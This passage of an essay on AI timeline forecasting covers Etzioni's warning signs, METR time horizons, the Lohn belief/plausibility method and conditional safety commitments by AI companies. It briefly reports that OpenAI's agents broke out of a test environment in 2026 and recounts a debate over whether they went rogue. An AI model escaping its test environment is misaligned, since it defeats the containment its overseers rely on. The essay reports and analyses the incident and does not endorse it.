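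The same is true of AI doctors, though the evidence comes mostly from trials. Etzioni's AI doctor would have to interview patients, consider complications and consult other doctors, not just read scans. In *Towards conversational diagnostic artificial intelligence* (2025), Tu and colleagues had actors play patients in text chats with either a Google system or primary-care doctors, and specialists rated the system higher on most measures. That is much closer to Etzioni's sign than image analysis is, but real patients are more complicated than actors following a script.

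Etzioni thought the most interesting sign would be a program that could decide what it needed to learn, label the data and choose the measure of error to reduce. He said people still did all of this for every machine learning system. By late 2026, OpenAI's agents were doing part of this work when they built environments for training and evaluation, though they failed more often than they succeeded. A person usually chose the task, and METR's researchers did not find model-designed evaluations useful, so this sign has at most begun to appear.

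By Etzioni's own standard, then, highly capable AI is closer than he thought in 2020. But the argument continues. In *Etzioni on AI*, Etzioni (2026) describes a debate with the physicist Max Tegmark about OpenAI's agents, which broke out of a test environment that summer. They disagreed over whether the agents had gone rogue or people had made a mistake.

A LessWrong user objected in *Response to Oren Etzioni's "How to know if artificial intelligence"* that Etzioni had chosen his signs by intuition, so they were as speculative as the forecasts he criticized. Cremer and Whittlestone (2024) offer a partial remedy in *Artificial Canaries*. They ask experts to diagram which advances depend on which others, and look for milestones that would make many more advances possible. This still relies on expert judgment, but other people can see the reasoning and dispute particular links.

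The more serious objection was to Etzioni's claim that there would be "ample time" to prepare after a sign appeared. The LessWrong user replied that human-level AI would not be far off by the time a machine could do a doctor's job, and compared Etzioni's plan to funding disease control only after a local outbreak had begun.

Whether a sign comes early enough depends on how long preparation takes. If the sign is a time horizon of one working week, people who want to be ready for a horizon of one working year have about 20 months at the pace METR has measured recently, or about 40 at the pace it first reported. The European Union's AI Act took 40 months to go from a proposal in April 2021 to a law in force, and most of its duties applied only later. Legislators who moved at that speed and waited for the sign would be too late on the faster trend.

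### What should change people's minds

An observation should change people's minds only if the competing views assign it different probabilities. Another saturated mathematics benchmark would hardly affect the argument now, because Naam and Witkin expect rising benchmark scores as much as METR does.

Without such a test, opinion can swing with the latest impression. Wiblin says in *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?* that his earlier video on why experts had come to expect AGI later was perhaps the worst-timed thing he has ever published, because the mood reversed just as he finished the research. He also notes that the programmer Andrej Karpathy dismissed AI agents as "slop" in October 2025 and two months later called them "alien tools" that were "rocking the profession". Wiblin found the new evidence of acceleration less decisive than it looked, partly because models still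 struggled with complicated real tasks such as running a business.

The table lists four observations that would better distinguish the views. Its entries are inferences from published arguments, and hardly anyone has committed to drawing these conclusions.

| Observation | People who trust the trends | People who think benchmarks measure the wrong thing | People who call the subject speculation |
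|---|---|---|---|
| At several companies, agents complete 80% of week-long assignments without help | The trend carries over to real work | Their main objection fails for this kind of work | People can now measure this ability, though machines far beyond it remain imaginary |
| Experts who don't know the source prefer AI research plans to those of good colleagues | The trend extends to work that a computer can't score | Progress isn't limited to tasks that are easy to check | One of the missing steps towards a self-improving machine now has evidence |
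| Output per worker in a rich country grows by more than 5% a year for several years | Capability came first and the economy followed | Adoption was faster than they expected | Large effects on the world are no longer hypothetical |
| The best score on the Epoch Capabilities Index doesn't rise for a year | The forecast dates were too early, perhaps by years | Developers have used up the easy gains | The extrapolation resembled the one for brain implants |

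The table has no column for people who argue only that capable machines are possible in principle, because none of these observations would change their view much. A year without progress, for example, doesn't show that a machine can't do what a brain does.

The first row would be the strongest evidence, since it tests the disputed step directly. It is far from met, because in October 2026 agents at OpenAI reached 80% success only on tasks of about 15 minutes. If that task length stayed below an hour through 2027 while METR's horizon reached several hundred hours, people who trust the trends would have to accept that the two measure different things.

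Economic growth is less balanced evidence. Fast growth would be hard to explain without very useful machines, but most people expect slow growth for some years even if the machines are excellent, because companies take time to reorganize. Even fast growth would not refute every sceptic. Narayanan and Kapoor, in their essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, count electricity and the internet as normal technologies, so a boom on the scale of electrification would fit their view.

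How much a flat year on the index should count against the trend depends on what could have caused it. Suppose a forecaster thinks there is a 50% chance that the trend will last several more years. If a flat year has a 5% chance of occurring when the trend will last and a 40% chance when it won't, seeing one should lower the forecaster's estimate to 11%. But saturated tests or a government pause could also flatten the index. If these possibilities raise the two chances to 25% and 50%, a flat year should lower the estimate only to 33%. Forecasters who write down beforehand which causes would excuse a miss have much less room to invent an excuse afterwards.

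### Acting before the question is settled

The International AI Safety Report, which about a hundred experts wrote for a group of governments in 2025, says policymakers face an "evidence dilemma". Acting early on limited evidence may lead to useless or unnecessary measures, but waiting for strong evidence may leave society unprepared and make it too late for some measures to work. The dilemma is worst when capability grows quickly compared with the time it takes to respond, as in the example of the AI Act. People can act sensibly without agreeing on a forecast, in at least two ways.

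One approach is to stop reducing the evidence to a single probability. *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk* (Lohn, 2026), a brief for the Center for Security and Emerging Technology at Georgetown University, gives the example of a six-sided die of which you have seen three sides, one with a star and two blank. One of the six sides is known to have a star, so the evidence supports a star to a degree of 1/6, which Lohn calls Belief. Only the two blank sides are known to have no star, so a star is possible to a degree of 4/6, which he calls Plausibility. If someone insists on a single probability, 1/3 is reasonable, because one of the three sides you have seen has a star. But that figure doesn't show the gap between 1/6 and 4/6, which comes from not having seen the other three sides.

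Lohn's subject is AI catastrophe, but the method applies equally to capability. He writes an expert's view as three numbers that add up to one: certainty that the event will happen, certainty that it won't, and ignorance. The probability is the first divided by the sum of the first two. Two people who both say there is a 25% chance that machines will do most desk work by 2035 could therefore mean very different things:

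| | Certain it will happen | Certain it won't | Ignorance | Probability | Plausibility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person 1 | 0.25 | 0.75 | 0 | 25% | 25% |
| Person 2 | 0.001 | 0.003 | 0.996 | 25% | 99.7% |

Person 1 claims to know the subject thoroughly, so new evidence should hardly change their mind, while Person 2 knows almost nothing and should change theirs readily. Lohn recommends that policymakers keep asking for probabilities but also ask how strong the evidence is for and against the event. These questions are easy to ask, and in the AI debate the answers would often show that people agree about how little they know.

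The method is less helpful for combining opinions. In one of Lohn's examples, two experts are 15% and 20% certain of an event. If the rest of each view is ignorance, their combined Belief is 32% and the Plausibility is 100%. If each expert instead assigns the rest to the event not happening, one standard rule gives 4.2% for both measures, while another gives a Belief of 3% and a Plausibility of 32%. Lohn acknowledges that this variation is an important shortcoming and that experts would still be trying to quantify the unknowable. The numbers also don't settle what to do. The city in the earlier example should fund its retraining programme if the chance that machines can do most desk work by 2035 is above 2%. If the evidence gives that outcome a Belief of 1% and a Plausibility of 60%, the threshold lies between them, so the council still has to decide how to act on its ignorance.

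The other way is a conditional commitment, which sets out in advance how to respond if AI gains a particular capability. Instead of paying for retraining now, the city could spend $20,000 on regular tests of what AI can do and promise to start the $1 million programme if machines pass them. Suppose starting late prevents only 80% of the loss.

| Chance that machines can do most desk work | Pay now | Pay if the tests show it |
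|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | −$950,000 | +$19,000 |
| 5% | +$1.5 million | +$1.93 million |
| 30% | +$14 million | +$11.7 million |

People who think the chance is 0.1% and people who think it is 30% can both vote for the conditional plan, since each expects it to do better than doing nothing. But the plan depends on losing little by waiting. If a late start prevented only 5% of the loss, the plan would be worth about $430,000 at a 30% chance, compared with $14 million for paying now. Whether there will be "ample time" is therefore also the main question about conditional commitments.

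Conditional commitments largely meet Nordmann's objection that writers forget the "if" in a conditional, because nothing expensive happens until somebody observes the capability. People also have to describe an imagined machine precisely enough to test for it. A mind that outthinks all of humanity can't serve as a trigger, since nobody knows how to test for one in time.

AI companies began adopting commitments of this kind in 2023, when Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy. At a summit in Seoul in 2024, 16 companies promised to define intolerable levels of risk, and not to develop or deploy a model if they couldn't keep its risks below those levels.

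Companies kept these commitments unevenly in 2026. Semafor reported in February that Anthropic had dropped its pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards, and would now pause only if it had a significant lead over its competitors. One would expect this weakness in a promise that a company makes alone, because keeping it hurts the company most when rivals are close. OpenAI followed its framework more closely. In August, Reuters reported that OpenAI couldn't rule out that GPT-6 Astra would reach the "critical" level for hacking ability, and that it had paused internal work on the model that didn't meet stronger controls. In September, OpenAI declared that the model had crossed the threshold. According to Axios, it restricted the full hacking abilities to a small group of testers. It released the model to other customers with those abilities blocked.

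Outsiders also can't trigger a company's commitment. METR's reviewers and Cotra have both suggested that Anthropic has crossed thresholds it set, but Anthropic holds most of the evidence and decides whether the commitment applies. In their debate that autumn, Etzioni and Tegmark both rejected leaving regulation to the companies, and both wanted to limit each AI system to the access its work requires. People can adopt that limit regardless of when they expect superintelligence.
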